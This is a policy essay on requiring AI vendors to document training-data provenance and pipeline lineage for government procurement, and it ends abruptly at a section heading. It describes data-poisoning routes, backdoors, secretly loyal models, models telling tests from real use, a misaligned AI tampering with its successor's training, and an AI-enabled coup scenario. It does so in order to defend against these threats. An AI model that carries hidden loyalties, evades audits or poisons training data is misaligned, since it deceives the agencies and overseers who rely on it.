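# Training-data provenance and pipeline lineage requirements for government-procured AI

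## Why a government buyer would want a record of how a model was trained

Provenance and lineage requirements are contract terms by which a government can oblige the seller of an AI model to document its training data and the steps that turned that data into a finished product. Interest in them has grown as governments have moved everyday work onto models built by a handful of companies. For example, the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, opened a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users by then, in a workforce of 3 million. The Gemini version is cleared for controlled unclassified information (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*), so it handles material that the public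 does not see.

The officials who buy such systems usually know little about how they were developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, found that policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop most advanced models, and that companies disclose little about training data and do so inconsistently. Companies withhold some of this information to protect legitimate trade secrets, but buyers still lack evidence that is hard to replace for this technology.

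### From web text to a finished model

A large language model is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and the most advanced models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Software sets these during training, rather than a person setting them by hand. It shows the model an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times.

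Developers and contract workers first collect text, code and images from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a standard format. The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which it learns to predict text that comes mostly from the web. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

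Post-training shapes the model's behaviour. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions or, for a medical product, radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score that rewards or penalises each attempt. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement-learning data therefore consists of tasks, simulated environments, graders, the model's own attempts and their scores, rather than a collection of documents. A growing share of post-training data is synthetic, meaning that another model or an earlier version of the same one wrote it.

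When a company releases a model, it either publishes the weights or, more often with commercial products, gives customers access through its servers. Customers usually use the model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers also continue fine-tuning after release, so the model that an agency uses in the autumn may differ from the one it tested in the spring. Sometimes different companies carry out different stages of development, and a record that covers only one of them will miss part of the model's history.

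### Why the weights do not give the answer

With conventional software, a suspicious buyer can ask for the source code. If a payroll program secretly copied salary records to an outside server, some line of the program would contain that instruction, and a patient reviewer could find it. A model has no such line, because its behaviour arises from all its weights acting together, and the training process found their values without anyone deciding what each should do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes. The field has produced real results, but the survey leaves open whether present methods are enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

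The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a model's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict its performance afterwards, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A buyer who cannot identify a model's dispositions from its weights or rely on tests to reveal them has reason to ask for a record of how it was trained.

That history has two parts, provenance and lineage, which people often confuse. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and who or what produced it. Lineage is the record of every step from source data to finished model, including each filter, mixture and training run. For a forum post explaining how to configure a firewall, the provenance is the web address, the download date and the account that wrote it. The lineage starts when the company begins handling the post. It might show that the post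 passed a language filter and a quality filter, was kept when duplicates were removed, went into a mixture that doubled the weight of technical text, and was used in a particular pretraining run, whose base model then went through particular rounds of fine-tuning.

Provenance and lineage can exist without each other. A company might know who wrote a post but not whether the final mixture included it. It might also have a complete log of every filter and run, all applied to text of unknown authorship. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from covert modification, lists the two separately in its recommendations, with source addresses and timestamps under one item and a log of filters and transformations under another. Usage varies, though. The same report calls a trail of snapshots from each training step "model provenance", but this is a record of steps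 and so belongs to lineage.

### Poison, backdoors and secret loyalties

A model learns its behaviour from data, so someone who can alter the data can alter the behaviour. A poisoned insertion is a set of samples placed in the training data to give the model a behaviour that its developer did not intend or did not disclose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes early attacks that ruined spam filters, and such damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Insertions that leave performance intact are a greater concern for a government buyer because they don't show up in those figures.

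A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The first published poisoning attack of this type, BadNets (2017), targeted an image classifier. Researchers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to give the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. In a language model, the trigger might be an odd phrase and the behaviour might be insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to engage. Tests that do not include the trigger will not find the backdoor. Examining the model directly may not reveal it either. NIST cites a finding that backdoors cannot be distinguished from features that occur naturally in the data unless the inspector makes some assumption about the attack.

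A secret loyalty is broader than a backdoor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. According to Kwon's earlier *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), an attacker who plants a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the response during training. An attacker who plants a secret loyalty supplies a goal, and the model works out which actions would serve it and when acting would be too risky. The categories overlap, since a password can switch a loyalty on. Banerjee and Aarne think the difference lies mainly in how capable the model is, and that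 the poisoning technique may be identical. If they are right, an insertion that produces a clumsy bias today could produce something much more strategic in a later model.

Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have trained narrow loyalties into openly available models, and that these survived audits that looked only at behaviour. They also point to a deployed model, Grok 4, which in July 2025 systematically consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company, which had built the model, called the behaviour unintended. That case should make a buyer cautious about what records can do, since they contain no evidence of an insertion if nobody planted the disposition. Banerjee and Aarne judged that full loyalty, where a model schemes for its principal over long periods without any trigger, was still beyond current systems, but they thought it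 might arrive in the near future.

A hidden loyalty in an AI model becomes a way to gain power when the model does many jobs. Anyone who wants covert influence in ten agencies would ordinarily have to recruit people in all ten, and any of them might talk. Copies of a model share the same weights, so one successful insertion puts the same loyalty behind an intelligence assessment in one department and the software of another. It can bias the model's work without making any single output look wrong. Banerjee and Aarne describe analysts whose tools consistently underrate an adversary, and policymakers whose briefings lean toward that adversary's interests.

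*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes the most extreme scenario. A chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation passes the loyalty to its successors, until loyal systems reach the armed forces and stage a coup. Every step is conjecture, and the scenario depends on AI systems doing most of the work of AI research. Smaller harms are possible without any of this. For example, a coding assistant could have a backdoor that makes it weaken software when it recognises a federal contractor's code, and backdoors are already feasible.

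### Who could insert poison, and where

Outsiders can add text to pretraining data because developers collect it from places where anyone can write. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. NIST explains that an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on such a list and put new content there, which the next company to download the dataset will collect. Banerjee and Aarne report a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. But outsiders don't control whether their text is used, since a filter may remove it or the developer may leave it out of the final mixture. It is also unclear whether such an indirect method could instil anything as precise as a loyalty.

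Insiders can access the post-training data, most of which is private. They can also study the company's filters and write samples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text, because they expect attacks from the internet and underestimate the threat from their own staff. But human feedback often comes from many people, so an outsider could also try to steer a model by giving a "thumbs up" to the answers they want it to learn.

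Executives are insiders who can often override security controls and can present odd requests for access as business needs. A foreign state can plant poisoned data on the public web, or it can hack the company or recruit an employee. In the scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials to learn how the filters work, then flood public repositories with code designed to get past them. Companies already use models to write code and produce training data, so a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers did not intend) might tamper with the training of its successor. Terrorist groups could try to poison public datasets by crude methods, but they would be less likely to succeed.

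The sources disagree about which of these matters most. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, while Forethought sees the greatest risk in the leaders of AI projects. They differ partly because Banerjee and Aarne ask how likely an attack of any kind is, while Forethought asks who could seize power. The difference matters for a contract because a log that the vendor keeps for itself is useful against a foreign service, but if the threat is the vendor's own leadership, the buyer needs a log that the vendor cannot secretly rewrite.

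### Davidson's three situations

Recording training data is one of several defences, and its value depends on the others. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Davidson, Forethought, January 2026), a rough research note, describes three combinations. Under Plan A, an AI company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt. It also audits the trained model by testing its behaviour and examining its internals, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way so that nobody can secretly add samples. The company can then filter the recorded data before training, or keep it to guide the audit afterwards. Plan B drops only the data tracking, and Plan C uses only the audits.

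Davidson guessed, without a survey to support it, that the leading companies were then at Plan C. If he was right, an attacker could swap the model for an altered copy, which is easier than poisoning the original. The attacker would fine-tune the copy or give it a hidden prompt, then put it into service without an audit. Even a perfect record of how the original was trained would not protect against this. A buyer who asks for lineage therefore also needs some assurance that the model in use is the one in the record.

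Davidson prefers Plan A because it gives defenders a strong advantage. Under Plan B, an attacker can use data that the defenders never see, with an arbitrary password as the trigger, and the audit has to find the result in the model alone. He expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually and would accept it only as a stopgap. He links the point at which poisoning could be catastrophic to AI systems matching human experts at AI research. Because such systems could speed up the engineering, he thinks companies will more likely than not have Plan A in place by then. If superhuman AI comes within a few years, he considers Plan B the likelier outcome, so he would give it about 55 per cent of additional research effort and Plan A about 40, although he wants companies to end up with Plan A. This timing matters for procurement because, if defenders can win only when a company has recorded all its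 training data, the company must start building the infrastructure well before the danger arrives.

Plan A could still fail. Davidson wants researchers to try an attack that starts from a copy of the model stolen midway through training. The attacker makes the copy disloyal, calculates how its weights now differ from the original's, and searches for innocent-looking data that would push the original in the same direction. That data could then be logged openly. As a defense, Davidson suggests treating anything generated midway through training with extra caution and admitting it only after someone has tracked and vetted its provenance.

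Others share his view that defenders have structural advantages, at least against loyalties. A loyalty needs a principal, and Kwon argues that the list of plausible ones is long but finite. An auditor can test whether a model favours a given government or its own developer, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be almost anything. Each such test takes more work than trying out a trigger. Kwon also expects a loyalty to need more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, for which a few hundred documents can be enough, and more data gives a filter more chances to catch some of it. To outlast one model, a loyalty must also reach the next, which means affecting training data or other parts of the development process that defenders can monitor. Kwon qualifies the argument about filters, because in experiments simple preferences have passed from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

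Governments also have the advantage of being able to buy from several companies. A compromise at one developer doesn't affect the others' models, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that officials use different models to check each other's work. The Pentagon already has three vendors on GenAI.mil, so it could try this now.

How much a training record would add depends on whether a company can document the origin of data at the scale of the web, and whether the record would expose a small poisoned insertion. Neither is certain. Training sets often contain trillions of word fragments, and a web address and download date do not establish who wrote a page or why. Even a flawless record would list poisoned data with the rest without identifying it as poisoned, and NIST warns that detecting it in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

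## What researchers and governments have asked vendors to document

Researchers have asked for the most detailed training records, but they cannot force vendors to provide them. Governments can, though their rules for AI vendors mostly cover the data that an agency feeds into a model. When the rules do cover training data, they usually require only a summary. None of the main American, European or Chinese rules requires a vendor to give a government customer a record of every document and every training step.

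### The list in *AI Integrity*

Banerjee and Aarne give the fullest list of what developers should record, including a source address and timestamp for pretraining data and the model that wrote each synthetic sample. Recording the model helps address subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through harmless-looking data. This happens only when both models come from the same base model, so a developer that knows which model wrote each sample can identify the risky ones, especially those written by the model it is now training. Reading the samples would not help, because Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning in the data.

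Bought data is harder to document because the developer did not collect it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to treat data from outside suppliers such as Scale AI with extra suspicion. They also want suppliers to provide either a chain of custody, meaning a record of who held the data and what they did to it, or a cryptographic guarantee of its origin. Banerjee and Aarne present both as topics for further research, so suppliers may not yet be able to meet a contract that requires them.

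The developer would also log every filter and transformation, mainly so that if poisoned data turns up later, investigators can look for the step that introduced it or let it through. The log is useful for this only if the filters worked as recorded, and an attacker could swap a good filter for a worse one or corrupt the examples used to train it. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore require several people to approve any change to a filter, and would have developers plant known-bad samples to check whether the filters still catch them.

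The developer would keep the datasets on write-once storage, where files cannot be overwritten, with copies in several locations. It would periodically recompute each file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and compare it with the original hash.

The most ambitious item is a snapshot of the model at each training step, possibly with the batch of data used, the random seeds and the settings. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so saving only the weights after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Training is also not fully repeatable, so an auditor who reruns a step may get slightly different weights and have trouble ruling out foul play. A more practical measure in the same report is a signed record for each saved checkpoint, listing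 its data sources, settings and test results.

Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST write voluntary standards for the most advanced developers, with three levels defined by the attacker each should withstand. The lowest level would protect against a team of about ten professionals with a million dollars, and the highest against a state operation with 1,000 people and close to a billion dollars. Agencies could then use a level as a benchmark in procurement. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the measures slow developers down, which is one reason companies haven't adopted them.

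I doubt a voluntary standard would do much to stop an executive who wants to plant a loyalty in the company's own model, because that executive helps decide whether the company adopts the standard. Banerjee and Aarne take this threat seriously. They are firmer about attack exercises, in which hired teams try to break in or poison a model, and suggest these could become compulsory by the third year for leading developers with large federal contracts.

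### American guidance and statute

The US government document closest to that list is *AI Data Security*, an information sheet from May 2025. The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued it with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies treat poisoned data as one of three main risks. They advise organisations to track where data came from, to log its path through an AI system in a signed ledger that accepts additions but no deletions, and to check hashes during storage and transfer.

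The sheet also covers customers who buy a finished model and never handle the training data. It advises them to seek assurances about the data and its sources, and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the developer's data was free of known compromised material. The word "known" limits the certificate's value, since a vendor could sign it in good faith while its training set contained poisoned data that nobody had found. The sheet's advice becomes binding only if an agency copies it into a contract.

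In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets procurement policy for federal agencies, issued guidance to carry out a presidential order against "ideological bias" in models that the government buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the guidance imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure obligations on AI contractors and told agencies to revise their procurement policies. Agencies must ask for an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to report problems, and model, system or data cards.

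A card is a short document in which a developer summarises how it built a model or dataset and how well it performs. The type of card matters because a vendor can supply a model card with one paragraph on training and no data card. Agencies can ask for more about pretraining and post-training, but OMB wants them to avoid compelling vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as weights. A buyer might learn from these documents that a developer filtered its web text for quality, but would not learn which text the developer kept.

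Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for contractors that develop or host AI for it. The framework must address supply-chain risks, including data poisoning, but the section does not require vendors to keep records of their training data. Section 1512 directs the department to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of its AI systems, covering threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks. Both sections give orders to the department rather than to its suppliers, so vendors will have to keep training records only if officials write that requirement into the framework and then into contracts.

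### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared contracts through which many agencies buy, so its standard terms affect purchases well beyond its own. It spent much of 2026 drafting AI clause 552.239-7001. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave contractors 30 days from the award to name every AI system they used. It also required them to provide, on request, system cards, testing methods, known biases and any other information the government needed to evaluate the system's risks.

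An official might have interpreted that last item broadly enough to include training data. But the duty covered only "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor with no records of its data would have had nothing to hand over.

GSA set stricter requirements for models in use than for their training data. When a model looked up documents to answer a question, the contractor had to ensure that it gave complete source attribution, with direct links and relevant excerpts. An official could then check the sources of an answer but still could not trace the model's training data.

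The March retention rules could have led contractors to destroy evidence. Contractors had to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. When the contract ended, they had to delete any model they had customised for the agency, along with all copies and derivatives, unless the government directed otherwise. If an agency had discovered a backdoor in such a model a year later, the contractor might already have deleted it, as the contract required.

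In June, GSA released a second draft for comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the draft barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments through "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts or other methods. It also exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets. A vendor could have called its data mixture a trade secret, and the agency would then have had to judge the data selection from the model's answers.

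GSA asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign control where changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the contracting company stayed the same. This question, which Crowell & Moring list among others, comes close to describing a secret loyalty. The June draft relied mainly on ownership rules and notices. A contractor had to give 30 days' notice of a planned material change, and had seven days to report any change that it found had increased bias or weakened safeguards. Under these rules, a contractor would report honest mistakes and openly planned changes, but not insertions that it had made deliberately or hadn't noticed.

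The final text is now in force. GSA issued it at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own acquisition regulations without first completing formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the text would take effect on 19 October and that contracting officers could add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is to follow, but GSA had not set a date. GSA also planned to add the clause to its main schedule of contracts in a refresh on 6 November.

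GSA dropped the ban that mentioned training-data selection. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions accurately. The government keeps the right to run automated tests on the model and can suspend its use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a contractor shows compliance by passing the terms on to subcontractors, collecting attestations from them and documenting its own checks. In these attestations, suppliers promise that they have followed the clause, but they do not certify which data a particular training run used.

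The clause mentions training data in one definition, that of a "fully open model", whose architecture, weights, code and datasets for training, validation and testing are all open to public inspection. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control terms down to such models, but they do for models whose weights alone are public. GSA therefore slightly rewards full disclosure, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect what the developer disclosed.

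The final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data. GSA adopted this narrower scope after industry comments, including one from Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, whom Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That is sensible for leaks of government data, but for poisoning, obligations should follow authorship. A company that trains a model, hands the weights to a cloud provider and never handles an agency's data appears to fall outside the definition, even though any poisoning during training would have happened at that company.

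### The G7's ingredient list

A software bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, an organisation can use these lists to find which of its systems contain it. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an equivalent list for AI. The cyber agencies of all seven countries issued them in collaboration with the European Commission. The group states that the elements are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation, though some G7 members may already require some of them under other laws.

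One of the seven clusters covers datasets and has ten elements. Four of them identify the data: the dataset's name, a description of its purpose (such as pretraining, fine-tuning or evaluation), its content and format, and an identifier such as a web address. With these, a buyer who reads that someone has poisoned a public dataset could check whether a vendor used it.

The fifth element is a hash of the dataset file. It lets a buyer check which version of a public dataset the vendor had, which is useful when poisoned data was added in a later version. It cannot show that the file was clean when the vendor computed the hash. Hashing also suits a fixed text file better than reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training.

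The provenance element covers some lineage as well as origin. It includes the sources or contributing organisations, the creator, the method of collection, and the steps used to process, curate and label the data. For synthetic data, it covers the methods used to create it, whereas Banerjee and Aarne want the generating model recorded for each sample. The G7 group sets no minimum level of detail, so an entry such as "public web crawl, deduplicated, filtered for quality" would arguably be enough, although it would give a buyer almost no information about who wrote the text.

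The next element is statistical properties, such as means and variances, where relevant. These might reveal a drastic change between versions of a dataset, but a few hundred bad documents in a web-scale corpus would barely change an average. The sensitivity element records whether the data includes personal, copyrighted or national-security information. The dependency element lists the software used to create, modify or maintain the dataset, including labelling and filtering tools, and should also record any larger dataset from which it derives. The element helps with security because a buyer who learns that attackers compromised a filtering tool could find the datasets that passed through it. The tenth element is the licence.

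The cluster on models adds the training methods and a hash of the weights or model file. It also has an entry for "lineage", by which the group means a model's ancestry, such as the earlier model that a developer fine-tuned to make it. No element records how much of each dataset went into the final mixture or which training run used it.

Whoever compiles the list signs it digitally, which shows who vouches for it and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer need not be the developer, and may enter the model's hash as unknown if it has no access to the file. Nobody is assigned to check the entries against the training run. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself warns that the list is not sufficient alone and needs to feed into tools that scan for vulnerabilities. Those tools work well for flaws already catalogued, but a covert insertion is by definition uncatalogued.

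### Public summaries in Europe, California and China

Some of the rules that bind developers most directly were written for models offered to the public, not for procurement. They address copyright, consumer information or control of content. Government buyers can also read what developers publish to comply.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets the form of the summary and applies to every such model on the EU market, including open-source ones. Providers must describe public datasets, licensed and other private data, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. For scraped text, they must list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by volume of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. The Commission's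 AI Office enforces the requirement and can impose fines.

The form collects only coarse information. Providers report the amount of training text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box covers one billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), a ten-thousandfold range. A public dataset counts as "large" only if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data used for that type of content. If a company trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset of 290 billion tokens would not count. Somebody interested in copyright can learn a lot from the form because large publishers will appear in it, but it almost certainly won't include an attacker's lapsed domain or small code repository.

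California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (as an estimate or range), the period of collection, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether and why it cleaned or modified the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law does not create an inspector, and it exempts systems made for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A defence ministry can read the public summary for the commercial model it starts from, but neither law requires the vendor to document the version tuned for the ministry's use.

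Of the three, only China's rules set a numerical test for the data. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, applies to companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public. A company must sample each source before using it and exclude the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. It must also keep evidence of how it obtained each kind of data, such as an open-source licence, a contract with a seller, a record of its own collection or the user's authorisation. In a safety assessment, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96 per cent must pass. An automated check covers at least 10 per cent of the corpus, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass.

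Those thresholds suit the main purpose of the Chinese rules, which is to keep politically forbidden, discriminatory and otherwise unlawful material out of the training data. A test that tolerates 4 per cent of bad samples would not stop an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents and who will have made them look acceptable anyway. The rules also bar the same person from both labelling and reviewing data within one task, which would make it harder for a single dishonest worker to slip examples into fine-tuning. National standards published in 2025 cover basic service requirements, pretraining and fine-tuning data, and labelling. The company or an assessor it hires does the testing, and the results support the company's registration with the regulator.

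| Demand | Data origin | Stage records | Finest detail | Who is bound | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Aarne | Source address, time, generating model | Every filter and transformation, signed checkpoints | Single sample | Nobody | Left open; agencies could use the standard as a benchmark |
| *AI Data Security* | Tracked origin, supplier certificates | Signed, append-only log | Dataset or data change | Nobody | The user of the data or model |
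| OMB guidance | A data card, if the vendor supplies one | Summary of training | Model or dataset | Federal agencies, and vendors through contracts | The agency |
| Defence act, section 1513 | None specified | None specified | None specified | The Pentagon, then its contractors | The Pentagon |
| GSA clause, final | None specified | Notice of harmful changes | Model | Contractors, and subcontractors that handle government data | The contracting officer |
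| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Sources and collection methods | Processing steps, parent model | Dataset | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU template | Main datasets and web domains | Short account of processing | Domain or large dataset | Providers of general-purpose models | AI Office |
| California AB 2013 | Sources or owners | Whether and why the data was modified | Dataset | Developers serving the public | No dedicated body |
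| China's TC260-003 | Licence, contract or collection record | Sampling results, labelling rules | Source, plus sampled items | Providers serving the public | The company or its assessor, then the regulator |

### Trade secrets and copyright

Vendors have commercial reasons to resist detailed records. Anyone can download much of the web, so a developer's advantage lies partly in how it selects and filters data and the proportions in which it mixes them. A full lineage log would reveal these choices to competitors. In a December 2025 lawsuit against AB 2013, xAI argued that the sources, sizes and cleaning of its datasets were trade secrets, that forcing their publication amounted to taking property without compensation, and that the law compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, finding the company's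 description of its secrets too general.

In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, warned that unnecessarily burdensome requirements in GSA's March draft can drive firms out of the federal market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". The coalition has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it also says its members account for a significant share of all sales through GSA contracts, so GSA could not easily do without them.

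The dispute over the GSA clause is weak evidence about what lineage records would cost, because no draft required them. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others complained chiefly about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and about the "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Vendors that fought so hard over those terms would probably fight harder over their data, but nobody has yet estimated what compliance would cost.

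There is also a security case for secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne, who want more records, argue that developers should keep their filtering methods confidential. A published log of every filter would help attackers write poisoned data that gets past the filters, and even a list of the domains a company scrapes most heavily would show them where to plant text.

These objections all concern publication, which a government buyer doesn't need. Open Future (2024), a European digital policy group, argued in the debate over the EU template that trade secrets should not be a blanket justification for withholding information about training content when there are legitimate reasons to disclose it. The EU eventually required a public summary, and most providers must also keep fuller technical documentation, including the data's provenance and curation methods, which the AI Office can request and must treat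 as confidential.

A procurement contract could go further by having the vendor deposit the complete record with the agency or a trusted third party, sealed until an audit or an incident. GSA's March draft partly did this, since vendors would have supplied documents under confidentiality protections and agencies could not have disclosed them without a specific legal requirement. Federal employees who leak trade secrets face criminal penalties. A deposit would also give the buyer a copy that the vendor's leaders cannot rewrite.

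Cleared government staff could inspect records on the vendor's premises when the records are too large or too sensitive to move. But inspectors who understand both training pipelines and espionage are hard to find. Banerjee and Aarne face the same shortage in their plan for attack exercises, and they would have intelligence agencies test the infrastructure and specialist firms attack the models. They would classify the results and share anonymised lessons with other developers. Record inspections could follow the same pattern, with a short public summary.

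Confidentiality does much less to protect vendors from copyright claims. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The case depended largely on where the files had come from, which is what a provenance record documents. A sealed deposit would keep such a record from competitors, but a court could still order the vendor to give it to the other side in a lawsuit.

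A vendor that has used doubtful data therefore has a reason not to create the record, and a clause that requires only existing documentation allows this. A legislature could bar the use of deposited records in copyright suits. Authors and publishers would have good grounds to oppose that, since it would use the government's security needs to justify protecting companies that had copied their work. Without such a law, an agency that wants accurate records will have to require them from the start of training and accept that some vendors may decline to bid.

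## What a full record holds at each stage of training

An agency that wants records from the start of training has to specify which ones. Suppose a pensions agency orders an assistant that answers caseworkers' questions about benefit rules and drafts letters to claimants. The vendor trains a model with a trillion weights from scratch on 10 billion documents, then tunes it for the agency's work. For each step, the vendor records the inputs, operation, code version, outputs, file hashes and who approved it.

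The hashes connect the steps, because a file should have the same hash when it leaves the filters as when it enters deduplication. If the hashes differ, the data changed in between and nobody recorded it. The invented vendor's record might look like this, with a hash for every file.

| Step | Inputs | Operation and code version | Outputs | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Starting addresses, crawler settings | Download pages; crawler 3.1 | 100 billion raw pages with addresses and times | Head of data collection |
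| Filtering | Raw pages, filter models, thresholds | Score and remove pages; filters 7.4 | Kept pages, reason codes for the rest | Data lead and a second engineer |
| Deduplication | Kept pages | Group near-copies, keep one; matcher 2.0 | 10 billion documents, members of each group | Data lead |
| Mixing | Documents, share for each source | Sample and shuffle; mixer 1.9 | Ordered list of document identifiers | Pretraining lead |
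| Pretraining | Ordered list, settings, seeds | Train; trainer 5.2 | Checkpoints, log of errors and restarts | Pretraining lead |
| Fine-tuning | Base model, example conversations | Train; trainer 5.3 | Tuned model | Post-training lead |
| Preference labelling | Pairs of answers, instructions to raters | Collect labels, train reward model; labeller 4.0 | Labels, reward model | Post-training lead |
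| Reinforcement learning | Tuned model, tasks, environments, graders, reward settings | Attempt, score, update; trainer 6.1 | Attempts, scores, checkpoints | Post-training lead and a safety reviewer |
| Release | Chosen checkpoint, test results | Package and sign; release tool 2.2 | Deployed model | Two executives |

### From the crawl to the training batches

The crawler downloads many pages, including a local charity's guide to survivors' pensions. It stores the guide as the server sent it, with the web address and the time, and gives it an identifier. Developers usually keep such information as metadata alongside the data, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance in language models. Engineers can easily lose metadata when they merge or convert files, so the identifier should stay with the text through every later step.

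The filters come next. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filters for language, quality and content, followed by deduplication, mixing and tokenization. A quality filter is often a small model trained on examples of good and bad text to score each page. Its record therefore needs the filter's weights and training examples as well as the threshold. If the guide scores 0.71 and the threshold is 0.65, it stays. The record should also list exceptions, since an insider could exempt a single website without changing the threshold.

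The vendor also needs a reason code for each rejected page. Someone who wanted the assistant to favour a particular pension firm could remove complaints about it instead of adding praise, and a list of the surviving documents would contain nothing suspicious.

The charity's guide may also appear on 40 other sites, sometimes with small changes. A deduplication program groups the near-copies and keeps one. If an attacker has republished the guide with one sentence altered, the program may keep the altered copy. An investigator could find this out only if the vendor had recorded which pages were in the group and how the program chose among them.

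Mixing determines how often the model trains on each document. If a source contains *n* tokens and receives a share *w* of a training run of *T* tokens, the model trains on that source *wT/n* times. Suppose the vendor gives 2 per cent of a 15-trillion-token run to a 60-billion-token collection of legal and welfare texts. That share is 300 billion tokens, so the model trains on everything in the collection five times, including the charity's guide and any poisoned page. A list of datasets without their shares is therefore a poor indicator of what shaped the model.

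The vendor should also record which documents went into each batch, because a document's effect may depend on when it appears in training. The developers of OLMo 2 saved a specialised data mixture for the last phase of pretraining, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that it significantly improved results on many tests.

The list should show the batches that the model actually received, in order. With only the shuffling program and its seed, the starting number for its random choices, the vendor could regenerate the planned order later. The actual order can differ because long runs crash and restart, and engineers sometimes skip batches that make training unstable.

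### Fine-tuning examples and human preferences

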